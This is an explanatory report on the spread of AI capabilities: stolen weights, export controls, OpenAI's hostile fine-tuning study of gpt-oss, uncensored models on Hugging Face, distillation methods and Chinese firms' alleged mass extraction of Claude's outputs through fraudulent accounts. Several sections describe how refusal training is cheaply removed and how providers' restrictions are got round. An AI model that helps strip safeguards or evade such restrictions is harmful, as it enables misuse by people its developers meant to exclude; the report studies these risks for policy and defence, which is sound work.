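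Estimates of how much work it would take to use stolen weights without knowing the model's architecture vary widely. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant guessed anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the developer had built in. The same participant recalled that getting Google's Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a paper describing the model and a faulty version of its code. Another thought that a thief could learn a good deal from the file itself, since it lists the size of each block of numbers and often its name. RAND likewise thought that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

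The top of that range hardly matters in practice, because a thief who can reach the weights can probably also take at least some of the code. The participants and Banerjee agree on this. Even with the code, someone has to install it on different machines and notice when the answers are subtly wrong. The setup guides for K3 show this, even though its makers want people to run it. A state has engineers who can do this work, and a syndicate can hire them.

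AI may soon take over part of this work. Willison (2026) describes a paper in which GPT-6 Astra interpreted and modified a model's weights supplied as plain text. Weights that fit in a prompt are far smaller than a file of a terabyte or more, so the result is only weak evidence that AI could work on such a file.

### Selling it or giving it away

Someone who couldn't steal a model's weights might still get them from someone else. Banerjee suggests that other states might pay $100 million or more for a leading model's weights, but doubts that the weights would be worth the price. Either way, a buyer with that much money is not a weak actor.

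Stolen weights would reach more people if the thief published them. Banerjee can imagine activists stealing a model and posting it because they believe in open software, but thinks a state would rarely do so, because it would damage its diplomatic relations if others found out. Others probably would find out, because a developer can train a model to respond in a peculiar way to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on any suspicious service. An activist or an angry employee might not care about being caught.

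If a leading closed model's weights were published, they would be less useful to a person with a laptop than the leaked LLaMA weights were. K3's download is almost 200 times the size of the file that Willison ran, and an evening of clever programming will not make up that difference. People without servers would need a host, and established hosts would presumably refuse to run a stolen model. Hosts willing to break the law would still give their customers only outputs, and those customers would have good reason to distrust them. Skilled recipients could distil the stolen model into smaller ones and pass those on, but they could try the same thing with an ordinary account, without stealing the weights.

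### What a stolen model adds to the free ones

Banerjee's best reason for doubting the value of theft is that the strongest open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the closed ones. The estimates given earlier range from several months to a year. Either way, someone who wants a model that no one supervises can legally download a slightly worse one, and a stolen model's advantage lasts until the free models catch up.

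Nevo, in contrast, said that theft might put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He did not think the arrival of better models a few months later mattered for misuse, since a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so when it is out of date. Both views can be right. Newer closed models do not make an old stolen one less dangerous, but newer open-weight models make the theft less important, because they give the same help to people who stole nothing. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance also falls over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor could match a stolen model two years later with an eighth of the original computing.

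Unreleased models are the important exception, because outsiders cannot buy their outputs. A capable thief would gain all of such a model's abilities. Banerjee sees the most value in a stolen internal model that speeds up AI research, which would mainly help countries that already have the chips to do such research. Other abilities might need less hardware. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and they are withholding their methods. ProtoThema reports that US officials did not consider the risk immediate or widespread. A criminal group that obtained an unreleased model with such abilities would have something unavailable through any account or free download, but it would still need someone who knew what to ask.

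### Export control of weights

For four months in 2025, the US government required a licence to export the weights of the strongest closed models. The requirement was part of the Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued that January, which was mostly about chips but also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The exemption for weaker closed models followed the logic of marginal risk, since restricting the export of a model's weights achieves little when a better model is available for free.

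The rule applied to a model's weights. Foreign customers could still pay for the same model's outputs through an API, so the government was in effect willing to allow access it could cut off later, but not the transfer of weights, which it couldn't take back. Because thieves don't apply for licences, the rule could reduce theft only indirectly, by restricting where companies kept copies and setting standards for how well they protected them.

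On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It called the rule overly complex and bureaucratic, and promised a replacement.

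## gpt-oss and modified open models: when one skilled group serves many unskilled users

Few people who want a model without safeguards need to steal one, because others have already altered free models to stop refusing requests and published the results for anyone to download. One free model that can be altered this way is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025 in two sizes, with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, plus 20% for overhead, the smaller model takes about 12 GB of memory and the larger about 72 GB. A good laptop can run the smaller model, and a single workstation card can run the larger one.

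### How dangerous OpenAI could make it

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI staff tried to turn the larger model into a tool for biological and computer attacks. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the finished model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that such figures describe only the published version, which an attacker can retrain.

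Wallace and colleagues assumed a capable attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Such an attacker could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could give it substantial further training. Acting as this attacker, they made a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, and others with extra training in biology and in hacking. They trained the biology version to use a web browser and find mistakes in laboratory protocols. They trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text.

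Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss mainly with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from o3 by working around its safeguards. In effect, they compared the most an attacker could do using gpt-oss's weights with the most they could do using o3's outputs.

The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, the two models scored about the same. The retrained model beat the expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats, but it scored below the experts at finding faults in protocols, even after training for that task.

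The hacking training made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, misused tools or abandoned approaches that had been promising, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% success on the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would risk being noticed when breaking into a live system.

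OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss fell short of High in both fields, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. An ordinary customer could therefore use a system that OpenAI considered more dangerous than anything a skilled attacker could make from gpt-oss, but only with OpenAI's safeguards in place.

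Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these scored about as well as the published gpt-oss. The researchers did not retrain the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI would not reveal which scores count as High, so nobody outside the company can check that gpt-oss scored below that level.

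### What newer models have changed

The study's reassuring conclusion depended on how capable gpt-oss was, and better open-weight models have appeared since. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model from December 2025.

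Hacking ability has risen most visibly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Across its tests, AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. That gap may not stay so small, since *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

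Z.AI's next model casts doubt on Wallace and colleagues' finding that extra hacking training added almost nothing. GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.AI attributes every gain to later training. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, according to Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*. Claude Fable 5 scored 78.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5. Z.AI has more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined, so this does not refute the gpt-oss result, but it suggests that a base model can hold much more ability than its first published version shows.

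The biology results are harder to update. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more readily than American models did, but its test measured how willing the models were to answer and how much detail they gave, not whether the answers were accurate. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of no leading open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued, even small open-weight models might reach High.

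### What it costs to remove safeguards

OpenAI's hypothetical attacker needed a large budget to add new abilities, but removing refusals takes far less. Wallace and colleagues brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero with little adjustment, and the model kept its scores on general science questions.

Researchers have had little success building refusals that survive retraining. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences tested by outsiders held for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a model that withstood thousands of steps. That estimate excludes the work of gathering training examples, and Casper and colleagues are unsure how much of an obstacle that work is. It may not be much of one, because Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety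 training and that an attacker can get the model to write them.

The modified models are imperfect but good enough to be useful. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 55 harmful prompts to a dozen models that developers had trained on material without refusals. These models answered 78% of the prompts, compared with 21% for the models they came from. Two AI graders rated the modified models' answers about 4.4 out of 5 for harmfulness and the original models' answers below 2.

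Customers can also weaken a closed model's safeguards if its developer sells fine-tuning, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023. Even harmless training data can weaken them, so a customer may do this by accident. But the altered model stays under the developer's control, and the customer has no file to pass on.

### Paying once for everybody

Fine-tuning a model can cost only tens of dollars, but most people would not know how to do it. According to the redistribution argument, they don't have to, because one capable group can alter a model and publish the new weights. An unskilled person then only needs to download the file or visit a website where somebody else runs it.

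If removing a safeguard cost $100,000 and 50,000 people used the result, the cost would be $2 per user. A developer who wants to keep a dangerous ability from the public therefore needs a safeguard strong enough to deter the most capable group that might publish an altered version, even if the average user couldn't remove it.

The skilled group does not have to intend harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains an open-weight model for its own work, then releases the weights for others to build on. OpenAI's study did not cover this case, because such a firm might have more resources than the attacker the study assumed.

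The website gives the unskilled user only outputs, as any hosted model does, but its operator does not want the model to refuse.

### Eleven thousand models

Lin and colleagues looked for evidence of this on Hugging Face. It hosts too many models to test one by one, so they mapped how 17,104 of them descended from each other and from public datasets, and used known cases to classify the rest. They labelled 11,598 models uncensored, and tests on a random 84 of these confirmed the label every time.

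Of the 11,598 uncensored models, 8,647 (about three quarters) are quantised, or compressed, copies of others, and roughly 2,900 were made by training, merging or editing. The total therefore overstates the number of distinct models. But the copies fit the redistribution argument well, because quantising is another job that a skilled volunteer can do once so that people with ordinary computers can run the model.

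The download figures need more caution because Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, whether somebody removed them or it never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is Mistral's original release and has almost 20 million downloads. Seven of the ten most downloaded models are original releases, and they account for about 73 million of the roughly 179 million downloads implied by the average of 15,461 per model. Only 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. One person or automated system may also download the same file many times.

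Most of the popular modified models are small. Nine of the ten most downloaded have their size in their names, and all nine have 7 billion parameters or fewer, which a laptop can handle. Developers' descriptions mention erotic role-play for 3,446 models and offensive cybersecurity for 413, which suggests that demand comes mainly from people who want sexual or otherwise unrestricted writing.

Lin and colleagues also found 52 websites running uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. The most common model, used on 18 sites, had 13 billion parameters. One role-play site had more than 14,000 active users and sold memberships from $19.99 a month. Its more expensive memberships added stronger models, including GPT-4, whose weights nobody outside OpenAI had. So some customers were paying extra for a better model's outputs, even though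 the site already offered uncensored models.

There was much less evidence of criminal use. Among 16,106 listings collected from three underground forums, Lin and colleagues identified 32 about uncensored models, which named 61 such models. Twenty of the listings promoted applications. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to set up a model, which spreads skill as well as weights. The search relied on model names, which sellers sometimes hide, so 32 is a minimum. The search also cannot measure how often criminals choose such models over ordinary accounts.

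Removing the files from Hugging Face would help only partly, because a third of the 11,598 models were also available on at least one of five other platforms. Hugging Face had marked 1,916 of the models as unsuitable for some audiences.

### When the altered model is too big

The survey shows that redistribution works for models that fit on a laptop or a modest server. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, where Tse and colleagues expect the risk to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Some of Tse's co-authors work for Z.AI, which publishes such models and benefits if people accept this view, but the models' hardware requirements support it.

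GLM-5.3, for instance, has 753 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Kimi K3. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German news report, puts the minimum memory at 217 GB. That is 2.3 bits per parameter, so the figure must refer to a heavily compressed version. Three of the 96 GB workstation cards described earlier could hold it, at a list price of $48,000. By early September, within days of the weights coming out, Hugging Face listed 37 versions of GLM-5.3 that volunteers had quantised, which takes little compute, but only three fine-tuned ones.

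Somebody with a laptop could not directly use an uncensored copy of a model this size, but a website could give her its answers if the operator paid for the chips. Tse and colleagues are probably right that well-resourced actors would have to do the work, but the people who benefited could need only enough money for a monthly fee. Such an operator would be easier to stop than thousands of private users, because it needs chips, customers and a way to take payment.

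A model's large size also limits misuse only until a smaller model can do the same things. The retrained gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests, and it fits on one workstation graphics card.

### Safeguards that last after release

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable approach than training a model to refuse. The model never learns the material, so somebody who wants to restore the missing knowledge has to collect the material and teach it to the model.

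OpenAI's own data filtering had little effect. The company removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. Once both models had been trained not to refuse, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. But halving a dataset is a mild measure, since a model can learn a good deal from the half that remains.

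Other studies have had better results. Casper and colleagues cite several in which filtering training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and some filtered models resisted thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. In one of these studies, led by O'Brien, filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training but discarded many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better on whole scientific fields than on general tendencies such as toxicity. It may be hard to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

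O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when they gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. A virologist would know which paper to supply, while a novice would have to find it or rely on the model to search. Casper and colleagues think that a model that knows little about a field may search it less well, as a person would, but they knew of no test of this on large models. If they are right, filtering would hold back novices more than experts.

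Staged release leaves the weights unchanged but gives defenders time to repair flaws before everybody has the tool that found them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It published the weights on 28 August. Z.AI said that its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high-severity or critical. It acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release.

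Z.AI's two-week delay gave defenders little extra time to repair software that runs on millions of machines. AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as the time defenders have to prepare. That gap is four to seven months, so the delay lengthened it by about a tenth. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, with no planned end date for these restrictions.

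Such restrictions can also block defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after safeguards stopped leading American models from helping.

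## Small teams that trained models on a stronger model's answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets someone with access to a model's outputs produce weights of their own, and it can be cheap. In 2023 a Stanford team made a small chatbot this way for less than $600. In 2025 another team needed only 26 minutes of training to bring a model close to one of Google's reasoning models at competition maths. But both teams were machine-learning researchers, and they started from weights that somebody else had trained.

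### How distillation works

If an insurer wanted a small model to sort incoming letters as well as a strong closed model does, its engineers would go through four steps.

1. They choose prompts, such as 5,000 old letters. If they have too few, they can ask a model to invent more.
2. They send each prompt to the teacher and save its answer.
3. They filter the results, removing duplicates, broken answers and, where they can tell, wrong ones.
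4. They fine-tune a base model on what remains, and test this student on letters that were not in its training data.

In the last step, software repeatedly adjusts the student's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the student predicts the teacher's answers. The two main ways to calculate the loss require different kinds of access to the teacher.

At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a student to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities. Applied to a language model, the loss for one token is:

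loss = −Σ p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

A team that has only the teacher's text uses a simpler loss:

loss = −log p_student(the token the teacher wrote)

Suppose the teacher gives "Monday" a probability of 60%, "Tuesday" 30% and "Friday" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. The loss computed from the teacher's probabilities is 1.02, and it reaches its minimum of 0.90 only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the teacher wrote "Monday", the loss computed from that word alone is 0.69, and it would fall to zero if the student became certain of "Monday". Only examples in which the teacher wrote another day would correct this. Over many sampled answers, the average of the second loss approaches the first, so the student can learn the same thing from text, but it needs more examples.

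Hinton and colleagues also smoothed the probabilities with a temperature, T. A model computes a raw score z for each option and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) ÷ Σ exp(z_u / T), summed over every option u

A higher T evens out the probabilities, so the student learns more from the options that the teacher thought unlikely. The full loss, as set out in *KDExplainer* (2021), has a second part that uses the correct answer, if the team knows it:

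loss = α × CE(correct answer, student) + (1 − α) × KL(teacher at T, student at T)

Here, cross-entropy (CE) is the simple −log p loss on the correct answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the first loss minus its lowest possible value (0.90 in the example), so it is zero when student and teacher agree. The number α sets the balance between the two parts. Raising T weakens the training signal from the KL part by a factor of about T², so Hinton and colleagues multiplied that part by T².

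Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues point out in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that APIs for closed models typically hide the teacher's output probabilities. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can calculate them, but this advantage is smaller than it sounds. The Chinese company DeepSeek had its own teacher's weights and still trained its best-known students on text alone.

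### What 52,000 answers taught Alpaca

Alpaca, the Stanford chatbot built on LLaMA soon after the leak, also learned from text alone. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people. They had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate similar pairs until they had 52,000, which cost less than $500, or about a cent each. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. The total of under $600 excludes the team's labour. The project took just under two months, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

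Five of the students who built Alpaca then compared its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. It also gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974. Taori and colleagues noted that Alpaca made things up more than text-davinci-003 did.

Gudibande and colleagues tested whether student models like this had gained their teacher's abilities or only sounded as if they had. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on roughly 87,000 ChatGPT conversations and answers that were already public, so they did not need an account. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

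A second set of student models learned from 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated from ten examples. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

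The small targeted set closed almost two thirds of the gap for the larger model. The broad set widened that gap but transferred ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA before this training also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge often mistook this style for accuracy.

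Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, which used about a thousand times as much data as fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to use that knowledge. Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks may even teach it to guess. They concluded that a better base model would help much more than further imitation of a stronger model.

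### Copying the working as well as the answer

Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and used the API of Google's Gemini Flash Thinking to get a trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that two Qwen models could already answer. They then picked 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces.

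Training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars. That figure covers only the final training run, not the 59,029 API requests or the experiments used to choose the examples.

Training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples raised the student's score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition for strong American school students, from 26.7% to 50.0%. A student trained on 1,000 random examples scored only 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, and the resulting model solved only one more problem than the one trained on the chosen 1,000. The student trained on the chosen examples reached 56.7% when the team's software stopped it from finishing and added the word "Wait", which often led it to find a mistake. The teacher scored 60.0%.

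DeepSeek took the same approach with far more data. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and six student models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the students learned from 800,000 examples generated with R1. The smallest, which can run on a phone, scored 28.9% on the AIME 2024 math exam, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But it scored 33.8% on graduate-level science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%, and beat GPT-4o on only one of two coding tests.

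The next table compares the results of several ways of training Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem many times and is trained to favor the attempts that succeed, so it doesn't need a stronger model's answers. The results for 920 examples and for 17,000 problems come from *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025).

| Further training | AIME 2024 score |
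|---|---|
| None | 16.8% |
| Reinforcement learning by DeepSeek | 47.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on 17,000 problems | 50.6% |
| 920 examples from R1 | 61.2% |
| 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% |

Training on the 920 examples produced about 80% of the gain that DeepSeek got from 800,000. It also raised the score on AIME 2025 from 8.3% to 50.0%. The base model cannot have memorised those problems, because Alibaba released it before the competition.

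These results can be reconciled with the failure of ChatGPT imitation. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the base model could already reason and that their examples merely activated the ability. Only 53.6% of the answers in their 1,000 examples were correct, which supports this view because the student evidently learned how to work through problems rather than what the answers were. The traces therefore also taught a style, but working in steps and checking them makes a model more accurate at maths, whereas a confident tone does not make its facts more accurate. Base models had also improved a great deal since LLaMA, so the traces were not the only cause of the better results.

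### What hiding the traces achieved

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now give customers a summary of a model's reasoning and withhold the full trace. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which whatever makes a model's output more useful and transparent to customers also makes the model easier to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a large campaign to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

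Showing users summaries instead of full reasoning traces seems to be weak protection against a capable copier. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that after reinforcement learning, small student models did about as well at maths whether they had first been trained on summaries or full traces. A small team would struggle to get enough compute for the reinforcement learning. Even with time on a British national supercomputer, Javaheri and colleagues lacked the compute to do it for models above 3 billion parameters.

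A small team can more easily use a teacher model with visible reasoning traces. Muennighoff and colleagues repeated their project with traces from R1 and got a better student model than they had with Gemini's. Other groups have published their own collections of R1's traces, which DeepSeek cannot withdraw. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reviews several of these collections. Hiding traces therefore mainly protects whatever lead closed models have over the best open-weight models.

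Published traces also save later teams from having to run the teacher, which can take more computing than training the student. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that R1 accounted for about 97% of the computing behind one 8-billion-parameter student. That estimate counts all 685 billion of R1's parameters for every token, but R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion at a time. Counting only the parameters in use lowers R1's share to about 60%.

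### Cheap attempts in 2026

*D-Skill* (2026) describes the cheapest distillation of 2026, which trained no weights. It used two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra as the teacher and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna as the student. An AI analyst compared their attempts at 99 spreadsheet tasks and wrote the lessons into a guide, which Luna then read before each new task. The guide cost $3.28 and closed 83.4% of the gap between the two models. With it, Luna cost 0.35 cents a task, about an eighth of Terra's cost. The guide therefore pays for itself after about 130 tasks, or about 250 if the $3.28 doesn't include the 99 pairs of attempts.

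Guides for harder tasks cost more to produce. In *Evidence Over Plans* (2026), strong models attempted 86 tasks in working computer environments, with up to seven retries each, and a full run cost between $852 and $2,126. Any number of cheaper models can then use the guides. Because a guide is an ordinary text file, it can still be used after the model it was written for is withdrawn, unlike a fine-tuned closed model.

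The gains can also be modest. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) turned reasoning traces into advice for four student models and improved 15 of 16 results, but by an average of only 3.5 percentage points. In one comparison, letting the student reason for longer beat the advice by 6 points, though it used more tokens.

For almost every model that Javaheri and colleagues tested, training on a teacher's answers (distillation) raised maths scores less than reinforcement learning on the same questions, and doing both worked best. DeepSeek had found the opposite at 32 billion parameters. The difference may be due to the teachers, since Javaheri and colleagues mostly used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is far weaker than DeepSeek's teacher, R1.

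### Every trained student needed a base model

The teams that trained a student all started with a base model that someone else had paid to train: LLaMA for Alpaca, Qwen for s1, and Qwen and Llama for DeepSeek's students. *Kakugo* (2026), a project that trains small models for languages with little training data, chose IBM's Granite 4 Micro partly for its open-source licence. Without a base model, a team would have to teach its student grammar, facts and everything else through the teacher's answers. Gudibande and colleagues thought that even a team starting from LLaMA 13B would need a dataset much closer in size to the one used for original training to match ChatGPT broadly.

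These teams needed both model outputs and model weights. The small team could use R1's 920 answers only because it also had the weights of another company's model, Qwen, to train on them. Without those answers, Qwen got about one AIME problem in six right.

The supply of weights may be less secure than the supply of outputs. Alderson points out in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that Meta did not release the weights of its Muse Spark models, that Alibaba has offered some models only through its API, and that licences are generally getting stricter. If new weights stopped being released, the base models people have already downloaded would fall further behind closed teachers as those improved, and Gudibande and colleagues found imitation least effective when the gap between base and teacher was large.

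### What a team without chips or engineers could copy

The easiest option for a small team is to use a student model that someone else has already trained on a stronger model's outputs, so the team doesn't have to collect any itself. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, trained on R1's outputs, scored 55.5% on AIME 2024. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes a little over 4 GB of memory, so a decent laptop can run it.

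The team could also copy a procedure by asking a strong model to write instructions for a recurring job and pasting them into a cheaper model. Anyone who can use a chatbot can do this. *D-Skill* automated a more sophisticated version of the process, and the team would have to check for itself whether the instructions helped.

A commercial fine-tuning service supplies the chips and most of the engineering needed to train a model on a stronger model's answers. The customer uploads prompts and answers, and the service tunes a base model on them. If the base model is closed, as in the OpenAI service that is now shutting down, the tuned model stays with the provider. If the base model has open weights, the service can give the customer the tuned weights, but the customer then needs a way to run them.

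The customer still has to choose the examples and judge the student model. Choosing examples was much of the work for s1's researchers, and the crowd workers in Gudibande and colleagues' study misjudged the student models. A team without technical staff is most likely to succeed with a narrow task whose answers it can check against its own records. The insurer knows which department eventually dealt with each old letter, so it can count the student's mistakes. It has no comparable way to check a student that gives customers legal advice.

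The stronger model's terms of use may also forbid the project. Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research partly because OpenAI's terms barred customers from using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models. A start-up's chatbot might count as a competing model, though a model that sorts an insurer's letters hardly would.

Distilling a closed model is also less useful for harmful purposes because the student cannot learn from answers that the teacher refuses to give. Gudibande and colleagues found that students also pick up their teacher's tendency to refuse. A criminal with no engineers would get more from a modified open model that someone else has already published.

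### When to keep paying the teacher

Most small organisations would be better off continuing to use the teacher model if their tasks are varied, depend on facts or change often. They would have to retrain a student model each time the task changed, but with the teacher they only need to write a new prompt. If the teacher is too expensive, the simplest solution is to use a cheaper model. Alderson says hosted open-weight models generally cost less than 10% as much per token as the leading closed models.

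For a narrow task that rarely changes, whether model outputs or model weights matter more depends on volume. In *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student replaced its teacher in one part of a larger system. The teacher cost $1.90 to $7.70 per 1,000 decisions, and the student cost $0.19 to $0.38, assuming its chip was always busy. At Nebius's rate of $4.50 an hour, one H100 costs $3,285 a month whether or not anyone uses it. The student therefore becomes cheaper only above about 430,000 decisions a month at the teacher's highest price, or 1.7 million at its lowest.

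If the insurer sorts 20,000 letters a month at those prices, the teacher costs it between $38 and $154. It could run the student on an office computer instead of renting a chip, since the computer would have more than two minutes for each letter. But saving at most $154 a month would not pay an engineer to build and maintain the student, so the insurer would need another reason to build it, such as a rule against sending customers' letters to an outside company.

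## Industrial distillation of American models by Chinese firms

A company that sells AI models but cannot get enough chips has much to gain from training on a stronger model's answers. In 2026, American companies and officials accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of collecting enormous numbers of these answers in violation of the sellers' terms. These firms have excellent engineers but much less compute than their American rivals. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI together.

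### The accusations in order

On 12 February OpenAI sent the House of Representatives' committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had been complaining privately since shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In passages reproduced in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically and had used intermediaries to get round its restrictions.

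Eleven days later Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the firms used services that resell access. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, to grade answers against set criteria, and to find inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted examples of coding and of agents using tools. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

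Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation while the firm was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that version within 24 hours.

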